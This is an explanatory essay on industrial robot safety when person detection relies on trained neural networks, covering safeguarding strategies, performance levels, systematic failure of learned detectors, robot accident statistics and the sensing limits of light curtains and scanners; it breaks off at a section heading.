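# Protecting people from robots when human detection is learned

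## What must a machine know about people to keep them safe?

Industrial robots move tools and loads with enough force to injure or kill anyone within reach. Robot safety is the part of machine safety engineering that prevents such injuries. For most of its history, it has not needed to distinguish people from objects, but that is changing in some factories. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl et al., 2026) describes a production hall where a robot arm works at a fixed station. Driverless carts bring goods past it, and trained workers walk through the same space, sometimes carrying boxes. The arm should keep working when a cart approaches, since nobody gets hurt if they collide. It should stop when a worker comes near, even if the box they are carrying hides most of their body from the camera.

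### Four ways to protect a person

Engineers have four broad strategies for such a floor, three of which differ mainly in how much the machine has to find out about its surroundings.

A fence requires the machine to know the least about people, because the control system only has to establish whether the gate is shut, which a switch on the gate detects. A fence also stops flying debris, which a light curtain cannot do, as Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019) point out in *Functional safety of machine controls*, their handbook for the German Social Accident Insurance. It does not protect someone who is already inside when the gate closes, so a person has to confirm by a manual reset that the area is empty. A bigger drawback is that fences disrupt work, since carts cannot pass freely and production halts every time a worker enters. People are tempted to bypass a safeguard that keeps interrupting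 them, and ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the current edition of the machine-control standard ISO 13849-1, has a subclause on minimising that temptation.

Stopping the arm when anything enters takes a little more information. A light curtain is a row of beams across an opening, and a laser scanner sweeps a beam over an area. Both are engineered detection, which means they work by a known physical principle and the maker can state their limits in advance, such as the smallest object that will break a beam. The floor can stay open, but the cart breaks the beam just as the worker does, so on a busy floor the arm would be stopped for much of the day. One remedy is muting, which temporarily deactivates a safeguard while material passes through. Muting depends on recognising the cart, which is much easier than recognising a person because the factory owns the cart and knows its shape. During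 muting, however, the curtain does not protect anyone who walks in alongside the cart.

A machine that stopped only for people would not need muting. It would rely on learned detection, which uses a model, usually a neural network that processes camera images, trained on many labelled examples of people and other things. The model contains no written definition of a person. With such detection, a robot arm would keep working beside a cart but stop for a worker. Kurzidem and colleagues aimed for this in a trial at their Fraunhofer institute in Munich. They consider cages, light barriers and slowed-down robots excessive restrictions on a shared workspace.

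The gain comes with a new kind of risk. In a light curtain, light reaching the receiver is positive evidence that the path is clear, so the machine also stops if the lamp burns out. With a learned detector, the machine may move whenever the detector does not report a person, whether the floor is empty or the network has failed to recognise a worker behind a box.

A detector makes a miss, or false negative, when it fails to report a person who is present. It makes a false alarm, or false positive, when it reports a person who isn't there, for instance by mistaking a cart for a worker. Many detectors compare a score with a threshold, so a builder can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold. Lowering it causes fewer misses but more false alarms. If it is too low, the arm stops for nearly everything, and the factory could have used a cheaper light curtain instead. Only misses endanger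 people directly, but false alarms reduce the productivity that justified the system and give people a reason to switch it off.

Power and force limiting, the remaining strategy, does not require detecting people. The designer keeps the robot's speed, moving mass and force low enough that contact stays below set limits for pain or injury. These restrictions also limit how much the robot can carry and how fast it can work, and a slow arm can still injure someone if it is holding a blade.

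Some jobs require dangerous force. Hauke and colleagues analyse a paper-cutting guillotine whose clamping bar can break bones and whose knife can amputate. Weakening either would spoil its function, so their design combines several safeguards, none of which has to recognise a human being. Covers close off every side except the operator's. A two-hand control keeps the operator's hands away from the moving knife, and a light curtain interrupts the cut if a second person reaches in. The clamp runs at reduced force in the one mode where the operator may be lining up paper beneath it.

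### Safety functions and their grades

All these arrangements, except passive barriers and purely mechanical limits, rely on a safety function, which is a machine function that reduces a risk and whose failure would raise that risk. The arm's safety function detects a worker and triggers a protective stop, an automatic halt of hazardous motion. It depends on a chain of sensor, control logic and drives, and a fault anywhere in that chain can make it fail.

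Engineers express the reliability of the chain as a dangerous failure rate, abbreviated PFH: the average probability per hour that the function fails in a way that leaves people exposed. In the simple case the rates of the parts add up:

$$\text{PFH}_{\text{function}} = \text{PFH}_{\text{sensor}} + \text{PFH}_{\text{logic}} + \text{PFH}_{\text{drives}}$$

A detector can therefore never use the whole allowance. The sum also depends on how the designer defines the function. In one example from Hauke and colleagues, opening a guard door stops five drives, but only two of them endanger the person at the door. Counting all five may push the sum over the limit, so Hauke and colleagues recommend redefining the function to cover only those two.

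ISO 13849-1 sorts safety functions into five performance levels (PL), from a to e. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 62061, its machinery counterpart, grade them by safety integrity level (SIL) instead. The choice of standard determines which scale a designer uses, according to ZVEI, the German electrical industry association. PL d covers the same range of failure rates as SIL 2, and PL e the same as SIL 3.

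| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Mean time to a failure, at the upper limit | Chance of at least one in 20 years, at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years | almost certain |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years | 83% |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years | 41% |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years | 16% |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years | 1.7% |

The two right-hand columns are calculated. The standard's model designs assume a service life of twenty years, which is about 175,000 hours of continuous operation. At a constant failure rate λ, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − e^(−λt). A machine on a single shift runs for roughly a quarter of those 175,000 hours, and a dangerous failure can cause an accident only if somebody comes within reach before a self-test or a technician finds the fault. But a thousand arms running continuously at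 the upper limit of the failure rate for PL d would have about nine dangerous failures a year.

The grade a function needs depends on whether the likely injury is slight or irreversible, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. The guillotine rates worst on all three and needs PL e. An arm needs PL d if it could maim and people constantly enter its space but have some chance of dodging it. Kurzidem and colleagues gave their trial detector the looser target of PL b, below 10⁻⁵ per hour. That grade is hard to justify for a machine that can cause irreversible injury, unless exposure is rare, escape is possible and a hazardous event is unlikely, or unless other measures have already reduced the risk.

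Failure rates per hour also suit relays better than detectors. A detector's miss rate is a share of images or of people, so converting it into a rate per hour requires knowing how often people appear. If workers come within the robot arm's reach ten times an hour, and a miss that lasts through the whole approach counts as a dangerous failure, PL d allows fewer than one missed approach in ten million.

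### Random and systematic failure

All this arithmetic suits one kind of failure. A random failure strikes by chance, as when a contact wears out or a stray particle flips a bit in a chip, and from enough identical parts an engineer can work out a rate. A systematic failure comes from the design, the software or the data, and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Swapping the part for a new one changes nothing, because the new one has the same flaw. The IEC 61508 definition, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), turns on the remedy: only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation removes the failure. (The Indian publication is identical to ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety functions.)

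Duplication protects well against random failures, because two sound parts rarely break in the same hour, but it can be useless against systematic ones. Hauke and colleagues give the example of two standard controllers working in parallel, where a single surge in the power supply can disable both. To reach a performance level, the designer must therefore achieve a good PFH and also take measures against systematic failure, such as careful specification, testing and the use of dissimilar components, which can't be added up into a rate.

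A trained detector's failures are mostly systematic. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains why, using a network that spots no-entry signs for taxiing aircraft. Once training ends and the network no longer changes, it is a fixed mathematical function that always gives the same answer for the same image, right or wrong. If the arm's detector misses a crouching worker seen from a certain angle in a certain light, it will also miss the worker in the next identical image. Safety engineers call this a functional insufficiency, a shortcoming of a system that works as built.

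It is still possible to attach a probability to such errors. Pai defines it as

$$\Pr(\text{error}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

where x runs over all possible inputs, Pr(x) is how often each occurs in use, and the indicator **1**f(x) equals 1 if the network f gets that input wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The indicator is fixed on the day training ends. All the chance sits in Pr(x), that is, in who walks past the camera and how they happen to look. An error rate is thus a joint property of the network and the place. If the factory issues new protective suits, the rate can change although the network has not.

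The formula also shows why looking twice helps less than one would hope. Successive video frames show almost the same worker in almost the same pose, so a network that misses the worker in one frame is likely to miss them in the next. Pai accepts this but still treats the errors as random when setting targets, arguing that random behaviour lies between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong. He insists, however, that engineers check the finished system against realistic sequences, in which the frames depend on one another. This seems defensible, though it leaves the harder part of the job to testing.

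Others would classify learned errors outright as random. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes giving the AI system part of the budget for random failures because it behaves probabilistically. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) calls all models of this type stochastic by nature. A survey of medical systems, *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021), disagrees. It reads IEC 61508 as classifying every fault of a learned system as systematic and likens a biased dataset to a software bug, but concedes that the standard is not explicit.

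Part of the disagreement is about whether the chance in detection errors comes from the model or from the world. Noise does matter, since a flicker in the image can change the result in a borderline case. But errors caused by a pose or garment missing from the training data are systematic. Engineers can reduce independent random errors by checking again or adding a second unit, but a second check won't remove a systematic error, and neither will a second unit if both networks learned from the same images.

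### A category without a definition

The first defence against systematic failure is a written specification. In the procedure Hauke and colleagues describe, a designer writes it before any other document for a safety-related control. It states, among other things, what triggers the safety function, how fast the machine must respond and what happens if the power fails. Someone, preferably from outside the project, then checks it for gaps and contradictions, and it serves as the reference for later tests. For a light curtain, the central requirement fits in one sentence: the machine must stop when an opaque object thicker than a specified number of millimetres crosses a specified plane.

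Nobody has written an exact specification for recognising a person. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) discuss this problem for cars in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, crediting earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues. The automotive safety standard ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can fully specify what each component does and check every refinement against that specification, but recognising a pedestrian may be "inherently unspecifiable". They note evidence that rules only partly capture the categories people use and that examples are needed for the rest, which is why engineers use learning. Kurzidem and colleagues call this a paradox because learning is most useful where an exact specification is impossible, yet the lack of a specification makes the result very hard to verify.

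In practice, training data take the place of the specification. They are a poor substitute, as *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) argues. A collection of images is necessarily incomplete, and it contains no separate statements that a reviewer could trace to separate hazards. On incompleteness, the Bureau of Indian Standards text says, "What is not in the data cannot be learned." Training does not count as a check either, because it fits the network to the same images. Inspecting the software instead is also difficult. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, observes that the techniques of IEC 61508 do not handle software whose inner workings are hard to analyze, and that statistical evaluation, the obvious alternative, remains controversial for safety software.

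Salay and colleagues conclude that standards should ask for partial rather than complete specifications where perception is involved. The builder can still specify a good deal, including which situations the data must cover. Kurzidem and colleagues also specify operating conditions, which are the environments, people and behaviours for which the system is meant to work. These include a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second and limb movements of 2 metres per second. Such figures limit how people move but don't specify how they look.

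Rules about appearance tend to reduce false alarms rather than the misses that endanger people. Salay and colleagues suggest that if every pedestrian is under nine feet tall, a program can discard any taller "pedestrian" the network reports. This removes false alarms but cannot recover a person the network has missed. To prevent misses, the machine would have to stop for everything that satisfies a rule true of all people. The rules anyone can state with confidence, such as that a person takes up space, are also true of carts, so the machine would stop for carts too.

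## What do the accident records show about how robots injure people?

On 25 January 1979, a one-ton robot at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, struck Robert Williams, 25, in the head and killed him. His is the first recorded death caused by a robot. The robot, which fetched parts from storage, had begun to run slowly, and Williams reportedly climbed into the storage rack to get the parts by hand, according to Guinness World Records' *First human killed by a robot*. Layne (2023) reports in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* that the robot kept working and that half an hour passed before anyone found him. A jury ordered the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, to pay his family $10 million. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, the family had argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a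 warning noise. If they were right, the system could not detect a man in the rack, before or after the robot struck him.

*Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) gives a much fuller account of a death in July 1984 at a die-casting company with about 280 employees. It reports the findings of a team sent by the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's research body for workplace safety. A robot there took castings out of a machine, dipped them in a cooling tank and fed them to a press, in a 27-step cycle that lasted about a minute. Two horizontal rails and a gate stood between the robot and the operators. The gate had an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when someone opens the gate, but there were gaps of 81 and 48 centimetres between the barrier and the neighbouring machines.

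An operator with 15 years' experience entered a robot's work area while the robot was running. He had an air hose with him, so his colleagues thought he wanted to clear scrap metal off the floor. The back of the robot swung round and pinned him against a steel "safety pole", which was there to block the arm if it moved erratically. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest because it had not completed its programmed movement. The operator of the next machine heard the hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before going to look. The man died five days later.

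Sanderson and colleagues suggest that the main cause may have been the man's behaviour. He had finished the robot manufacturer's training course three weeks earlier, and both the course and his colleagues had warned him not to go in during automatic operation. That seems to understate the layout's role, because people could bypass the interlocked gate through an 81-centimetre gap beside it. The investigators also report that neither the operator nor the managers had noticed that the robot could crush someone against the pole. After the accident, the company put up a fence and closed the gaps.

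The investigators also compared the case with four earlier deaths in Japan. A repairman climbed a safety fence while the robot was running, and another worker climbed over a conveyor to remove a defective part. A third man restarted a robot before he was clear of it. In the fourth case, someone started a welding robot while a colleague was still within its reach. Sanderson and colleagues saw the same pattern in all five deaths: trained people went into the robot's area to fix a problem, and the robot hit them from behind and crushed them against other equipment. They expected future deaths to look similar.

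### How many people have robots killed?

Later deaths in the United States looked similar, judging from a count by Layne, a NIOSH researcher. He used the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government files. The census had no separate code for robots, so Layne searched the short narrative in each entry for words such as "robot", "cobot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton". He then read each result and kept only the deaths in which a robot had played a part.

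He found 41 deaths from 1992 to 2017. Stationary robots accounted for 34 of them (83%) and mobile ones for seven. In 32 cases (78%), the narrative describes a robot that hit or caught the person while moving under its own power. Maintenance comes up in 24, and 17 of those narratives specify the kind. In 12 of the 17, it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

The true share of maintenance deaths is probably higher than 24 in 41, because a narrative can omit the task. Layne found maintenance in 8 of 19 narratives from the first half of the period and in 16 of 22 (73%) from the second. The share of narratives that gave the type of robot also rose, from about half to nine-tenths. Record-keepers were writing more, and the Bureau greatly expanded the space for narratives in 2011. The later figure may therefore be the better estimate, though it comes from only 22 deaths.

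When NIOSH opened a research centre for workplace robotics in 2017, it announced that its researchers had identified 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015 (Occupational Health & Safety, *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center*, 2017). Layne covered two more years yet found 20 fewer deaths. ISHN's *NIOSH announces new robotics research center* (2017) traces the 61 to the same census Layne used, so the data source cannot explain the gap, which remains unexplained. Layne does not mention the earlier figure.

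The counts most likely differ because the researchers selected cases differently. Layne writes that robots have no "succinct or unambiguous definition", and he excluded cases in which the word appeared only in a description of the victim's usual duties. An earlier count that kept such cases, or that treated more kinds of automatic machinery as robots, would have been higher. NIOSH seems to have settled on the lower number, 41, which appears in its overview *Robotics in the Workplace*. But Layne believes that 41 is an undercount, partly because he did not search for terms such as "manipulator" or "autonomous mobile robot".

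Keyword searches of accident records can include deaths that robots didn't cause and miss injuries that they did. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety rules, publishes summaries of accidents it has investigated. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" lists 20 events from January 2019 to February 2024, including nine deaths, one of which was from natural causes. The list omits a February 2019 accident in which a robotic arm ruptured a worker's intestines. The Machine Record, a register of incidents involving automated machines, includes OSHA's summary of that accident in *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*.

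### Injuries and compensation claims

Deaths are rare enough that a few doubtful cases can change the conclusions, so injury records should be more informative. The largest American collection comes from Ohio. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched the state insurer's files and found 2,399 possible cases. Three reviewers read each one and kept 1,076. Of these, 85% were minor, involving only medical treatment or at most a week off work, and one was for a death.

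Many of these injuries did not involve a robot hitting anyone. Contact with objects or equipment accounts for 58% of the claims, but this category also includes people who walked into a stationary robot. Overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, accounts for 21%. Slips, trips and falls account for another 11% of the claims but nearly 30% of the total cost. Even a perfect person detector would have prevented few of the strains or falls.

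Claims fell by 51% over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues think new safety standards may have contributed, but they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers. Without rates, we can't tell whether claims fell because robots became safer or because fewer people worked near them. In manufacturing, annual claims dropped from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020, though pandemic shutdowns may have lowered the 2020 figure.

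The study's reviewers could tell that the robot was in a cage in 13.9% of claims and that it was not in 31.2%. In the remaining 55%, the narrative gave too little information. The roughly two-to-one ratio of uncaged to caged robots therefore covers fewer than half of the claims. It also can't show that uncaged robots are more dangerous, because nobody knows how many of Ohio's robots had cages or how many people worked around each kind.

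Suresh and colleagues coded 75.7% of claims as "collaborative", which refers to the type of application. Their examples are assembly, material handling, inspection and welding, and conventional industrial robots do all of these. The figure therefore does not show that collaborative robots, which are designed to work beside people without a fence, caused three-quarters of the injuries. A reader could easily conclude this from the abstract, which says that most claims involved robotic arms for collaborative applications in a shared workspace. Reviewers assigned the code from narratives of one to three sentences, and the main alternative was "autonomous/automatic", which they used for a driverless cart, for instance.

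The 75.7% of claims coded as collaborative is best understood as the share in which someone was doing a job that involved a robot, whether or not the robot had a cage. Reviewers coded 815 claims as collaborative but could confirm the absence of a cage in only 336 claims of any kind, so at least 479 of the "collaborative" claims involved a robot that had a cage or might have had one. Welders were also the largest single occupation among the claimants.

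*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the severe injury reports that employers must send to OSHA. Stationary robots caused 54 of these accidents, with 66 injuries, mostly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, with 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet. *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry* explains that the reports include only amputations, lost eyes and hospital admissions. They also cover only 32 of 54 US states and territories, because the other 22 run their own enforcement programmes.

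What a detector needs to see depends on the injury it is meant to prevent. When a robot arm crushes a chest or a cart breaks a foot, the machine has hit someone who is too close. But a worker who loses a finger in a fixture is often standing where the job requires, so detecting a person would not help because someone is always there. Sanders and colleagues therefore call for guards and for collision avoidance that can detect individual extremities, which is harder than detecting a whole body.

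South Korea's records show a similar pattern. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, collected 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019. In 52% of them the robot caught or crushed the person, and in 36% it collided with them. Hands and fingers were the most common site of injury, at 31%. Maintenance accounted for 43% of the accidents, and installation or preparation for 11%. The other 46% happened "in operation", but Lee and colleagues explain that these involved abnormal jobs, such as removing a foreign object without stopping the robot properly. Operation and repair are hard to separate in practice, and Layne's maintenance category would probably have included some of these accidents.

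Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, most often "access to dangerous places or parts". Like the verdict on the 1984 death, this explanation is weak because it describes where the person was but not why the robot was still moving. The researchers also blame heavy workloads, haste and tight deadlines, all of which an employer can change.

They also say that South Korea has more than twice as many robot accidents as other OECD countries. But it also has the most robots relative to its workforce, with 1,000 for every 10,000 employees in 2021, according to Kim in the Associated Press report *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*. Comparisons of severity are just as unreliable. Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* cites national statistics showing 355 casualties from 2011 to 2020, including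 29 deaths. That is about one death in 12 casualties, compared with one in more than a thousand claims in Ohio. Any real difference in lethality is surely smaller than this ninetyfold gap, because Ohio's figures include bruises and strained backs, while the Korean ones evidently include far fewer minor injuries.

### The man and the box

One Korean accident became known around the world as a failure to recognise a person. On the evening of 7 November 2023, a robot that lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong county seized a man in his forties and crushed his face and chest. He worked for a company that installs robots and had come to check that it was working properly. Asia Business Daily reported the next day that police believed the robot's sensor had misidentified him as a box.

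Within a day, the police gave a different account. The head of investigations told reporters that the robot "simply picks up boxes and puts them on pallets" and was not an advanced one with artificial intelligence. A second official, who spoke anonymously, said security video showed the man near the robot holding a box, and that this had probably triggered it. He told Kim it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". The police thought human error more likely than a fault in the machine, but had not ruled out a defect. All these statements were made within two days of the death, and none is the finding of a completed investigation.

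In both accounts, the sensor was part of the production process and was there to find boxes for the arm to pick up. Neither account mentions a safety function that should have stopped the arm because a man was within reach, so the robot did not miss him in the sense that matters for safety. A sensor that starts a movement can be as dangerous as one that fails to stop it. Layne describes an earlier American death in which somebody accidentally tripped a light sensor and a robotic platform struck the victim.

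The same county had another death in September 2026. A robot was stacking export goods on pallets in a test run at a food factory when it developed a fault. Staff stopped it, dealt with the fault and told everyone to leave the area. They restarted it without noticing that a contractor's employee, also in his forties, was still inside, arranging products on a pallet. The robot crushed his upper body, and he died four days later, according to Seol (설, 2026), in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망*. Police and the labour ministry were still investigating at the end of that month.

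An Australian case from January 2025 had a similar cause and a better outcome. A robotic arm in a Queensland packaging factory started moving again, knocked a worker over and pressed down on them, breaking three ribs. The company had no procedure for isolating the robot from its power, and no safeguard that brought the arm to a safe state before people went in. The state's work safety prosecutor, OWHSP (2026), reports that a court fined the company $125,000 in July 2026. Both robots could have been made safe without new technology, by making sure that they could not move while a person was inside.

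### Would better detection have saved them?

Lockout is the usual way to keep a machine from restarting during repairs. A worker disconnects the power, fastens the switch in the off position with a personal padlock and keeps the key until the job is done, so nobody else can restart the machine by mistake. If several people go in, each adds a lock. The method doesn't depend on a sensor or on anyone seeing or counting the people inside.

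Layne's figures allow a rough estimate of how many deaths lockout could have prevented. Of his 41 deaths, 24 involved maintenance and 32 involved a robot moving under its own power. Those add up to 56, so at least 15 deaths, more than a third of the total, must have involved both. Lockout should have prevented nearly all of these, because it would have cut the robot's power before maintenance began. That leaves at most 17 of the 32 deaths with no mention of maintenance, and detection during normal production looks most relevant to those.

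Workers cannot always lock out a robot's power, because some faults show up only when the robot moves. In March 2018, a 63-year-old American worker entered a robot cell to adjust a sensor, then had the operator restart the equipment to test the repair. The worker watched two full cycles without incident and stepped into one robot's area during the third. The robot came down and pushed the worker's head onto a metal fixture, according to the OSHA summary in The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*. Locking out the power would have made the test impossible, but a sensor that detected people inside the cell could have stopped the robot if nobody had switched that sensor off for the test.

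An interlocked door also may not protect a worker who closes it from the inside, because the interlock allows the machine to run when the door is closed. The worker with the ruptured intestines in 2019 had done this after going into a machine to find a fault in a laser. The remedy is a manual reset outside the fence after someone has checked that the area is empty, but the Goseong death of 2026 shows how that check can fail. Detection inside the fence would back up the check.

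Detection also has to cover the space where the machine can injure someone. In 2015, a driverless forklift at a water-bottling plant in Washington State stopped and sounded an alarm because its sensors had found something in its path. A 45-year-old dock coordinator went to remove what was probably a piece of plastic stuck to the forks. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues think he was bending or kneeling under the raised forks, outside the sensors' view (*FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*). Once the obstruction was gone, the truck resumed work automatically and the forks came down on him. The sensors had worked as built. The manufacturer's instructions required an emergency stop before anyone cleared an obstruction, so his safety depended on remembering a rule. If the truck had been designed to wait for someone to press a button after every such stop, it would have protected him without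 detecting anything more.

In other accidents, an ordinary sensor would have been enough to prevent the injury. According to OSHA's summary in The Machine Record's *Employee Amputates Finger While Loading Robotic Weld Fixture*, a worker lost an index finger in March 2021 while loading a robotic welding station that had no light curtain.

For six of these accidents, the table gives a judgement on whether each measure would probably have protected the person. The published accounts are short, so a fuller investigation could change some of these judgements.

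| Accident | Cutting the power first | Detecting any object | Telling people from objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die-casting robot, 1984 | Yes | Yes, with sensors across the gaps | Not needed |
| Driverless forklift, 2015 | Yes, by emergency stop | Only with a view under the forks | Perhaps, since the forks normally carry loads |
| Robot cell after a sensor repair, 2018 | No, the test needed a moving robot | Yes, if left on during the test | Not needed |
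| Welding station, 2021 | No, this was normal production | Yes, with a light curtain | Not needed |
| Vegetable packing plant, 2023 | Unclear, he was checking the robot | Probably, if left on during the check | Perhaps, since boxes come and go all day |
| Palletising robot, 2026 | Yes | Difficult among stacked goods | Probably useful |

The last row is the strongest case for learned detection. The boxes and pallets in a palletising area move and change shape as the stack grows, so a sensor that reacts to any object would keep the robot from restarting unless the sensor covered only the empty floor. A camera system that recognised people could in principle have found the man among the goods, but the image would have been difficult because he was bending over a pallet and products hid part of his body.

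In most of the other accidents, the machine's ability to tell a person from a box made no difference, because nothing should have been moving in that space. Learned detection would help there only indirectly, by reducing needless stops and the temptation to bypass safeguards. Several of the early victims had gone around or over a barrier, but the records don't show how many injuries begin with someone disabling a safeguard out of impatience, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

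The records also can't show how reliable any detector is, because none of these collections includes how long robots ran or how long people spent near them. Sanderson and colleagues cite a rare exception from Sweden, where there was one accident for every 40 robots in 1977, but that rate is old and is per robot rather than per hour of exposure. American death counts stayed steady while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000, which suggests that the risk per robot has fallen. The counts don't show whether the cause was sensors, fences, training or a lack of people nearby.

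The narratives give even less detail about detection. They seldom report whether a sensor covered the place where the person stood, whether it was switched on, or whether it detected them. Schoonover and colleagues complain that injury databases lack standard codes for robots and details of how each accident happened, and Suresh and colleagues would like reports to include the robot's model number. Identifying a miss by a trained network would also require the detector's software version and its recorded output from the seconds before the accident. None of the accounts described here mentions a learned detector, but this is not evidence that learned detection is safe, because few of them describe any sensor in detail and most predate the use of such detectors in factories.

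The records show that maintaining sensors can put workers in danger. The maintenance tasks in Layne's fatal cases included cleaning a sensor. The worker who died in 2018 had just adjusted one, and according to first reports, the man in Goseong in 2023 was checking whether a robot's sensor worked. OSHA's list includes another worker, who broke a leg in August 2020 while adjusting a sensor on a robot. Cameras also get dirty and drift out of alignment, so a detection system that keeps people safe during production will also give technicians new reasons to go inside the fence.

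## How did robots come to work without fences?

The first industrial robot, the Unimate, followed a stored list of commands to handle parts weighing up to 500 pounds. Its makers showed it to the public in Chicago in 1961, and General Motors put it to work in a die-casting factory, according to the American National Standards Institute's overview *ISO 10218-1:2025*. A robot following stored commands moves the same way whether or not someone is nearby, so the obvious protection was a fence with an interlocked gate.

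Engineers have since replaced the fence in stages. A light curtain can replace the gate or one side of the enclosure, so that workers and pallets can pass through. A safety laser scanner protects an area of floor without any enclosure, and a safety-rated 3D camera protects a volume of space. Power and force limiting went further and let the robot touch people, and manufacturers sold arms designed for it as "collaborative robots", or cobots. Nelson Shea chaired the international working group that revised the main robot safety standard. In *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025), she points out that a finished "robot cell" no longer implies guards, fences or cages, only that people are safe from its risks.

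### What the sensors detect

The width and spacing of a light curtain's beams determine the size of the smallest object it can reliably detect, called its detection capability. Suppose the beams are 10 mm wide and their centres are 20 mm apart. An opaque rod 30 mm thick completely blocks at least one beam wherever it crosses, so a tester can pass it through the curtain at any height and expect the machine to stop every time. A thinner rod might not completely block any beam, so the maker states a detection capability of 30 mm.

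Fingers can get some way through such a curtain before anything 30 mm thick crosses a beam. The designer therefore moves the curtain back from the hazard by an extra distance C. For a detection capability of d millimetres, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the rule as

$$C = 8\,(d - 14)\ \text{mm}$$

A light curtain with 30 mm resolution needs an extra 128 mm of distance from the hazard. At 14 mm resolution, no extra distance is needed because a finger is enough to break a beam.

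A safety laser scanner sends out pulses of light in a fan and times the echoes to measure the distance to each reflecting surface. The gap between neighbouring pulses widens with distance. If they are half a degree apart, the gap is about 35 mm at four metres and 70 mm at eight, so at long range a thin leg could stand between two pulses. Dark surfaces also reflect little light. Testers therefore use test pieces with a specified size and reflectance, and a supplier may state different detectable sizes for different ranges, as *3D detection zone* (2026) explains. That guide, from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), covers sensors that monitor a volume.

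Scanners often have two fields. In the robot cells that *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes, a horizontal scanner monitors an inner protective field, where a person's presence stops the robot, and an outer warning field, where it slows the robot down. Between the two boundaries, d₀ and d₁, the robot's speed rises in a straight line with the distance d to the person:

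$$v = v_{\text{nominal}} \cdot \frac{d - d_0}{d_1 - d_0}$$

With boundaries at 1.5 and 3 metres, the robot runs at half speed when someone is 2.25 metres away. A horizontal scan detects legs but not an arm stretched out above it. DGUV allows 1,200 mm for someone bending forward and reaching over the scanned field.

A 3D camera or 3D laser scanner can close this gap by monitoring the space above the floor as well. Stereo cameras, a common type, calculate depth from how far a point shifts between two images, and their depth measurements become less precise with distance. The technical specification for these cameras, IEC TS 61496-4-3, requires the manufacturer to state how far off a measured position can be. The test piece for whole-body detection may be at most 200 mm in diameter.

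DGUV gives the example of a 3D sensor mounted above a robot, with a cylindrical detection zone around the arm. The zone has to stop short of the floor, or the sensor would detect the floor as an intruder, but a gap of more than 200 mm could let someone crawl underneath. The space between the cylinder and the sensor also has to be part of the zone, because anything there hides whatever is below it.

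*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) states that sensors built to this specification can now provide certified real-time tracking of humans. However, the test pieces represent people only by size, shape and reflectance, so a sensor can pass even if it cannot tell a worker from a cart.

Because the scanner doesn't need to recognise a person, its maker can also state its limits in advance. Testers know that thin, dark and distant objects are hard to detect. A scanner that detects the thinnest and darkest permitted cylinder at full range should also detect one that is thicker, lighter or closer. There are exceptions, such as when a strong reflector near the scanner distorts its measurements, and the designer adds extra distance to allow for them. A worker's posture and clothing matter only if they change the size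 or reflectance of the surface the light hits. Nobody has a comparable scale for learned detection that ranks people by how hard they are to detect.

Unlike a fence, the boundary of a sensor's protective zone is invisible. DGUV's research institute simulated an assembly job in virtual reality and observed how people behaved around such a 3D zone. Some kept well away from it. Others planned their routes for speed and accepted setting off a stop if it did not reduce production much. Floor markings combined with a warning zone were effective in preventing violations, but floor markings alone may not be enough, since the boundary also runs through the air at arm height.

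### The standards catch up

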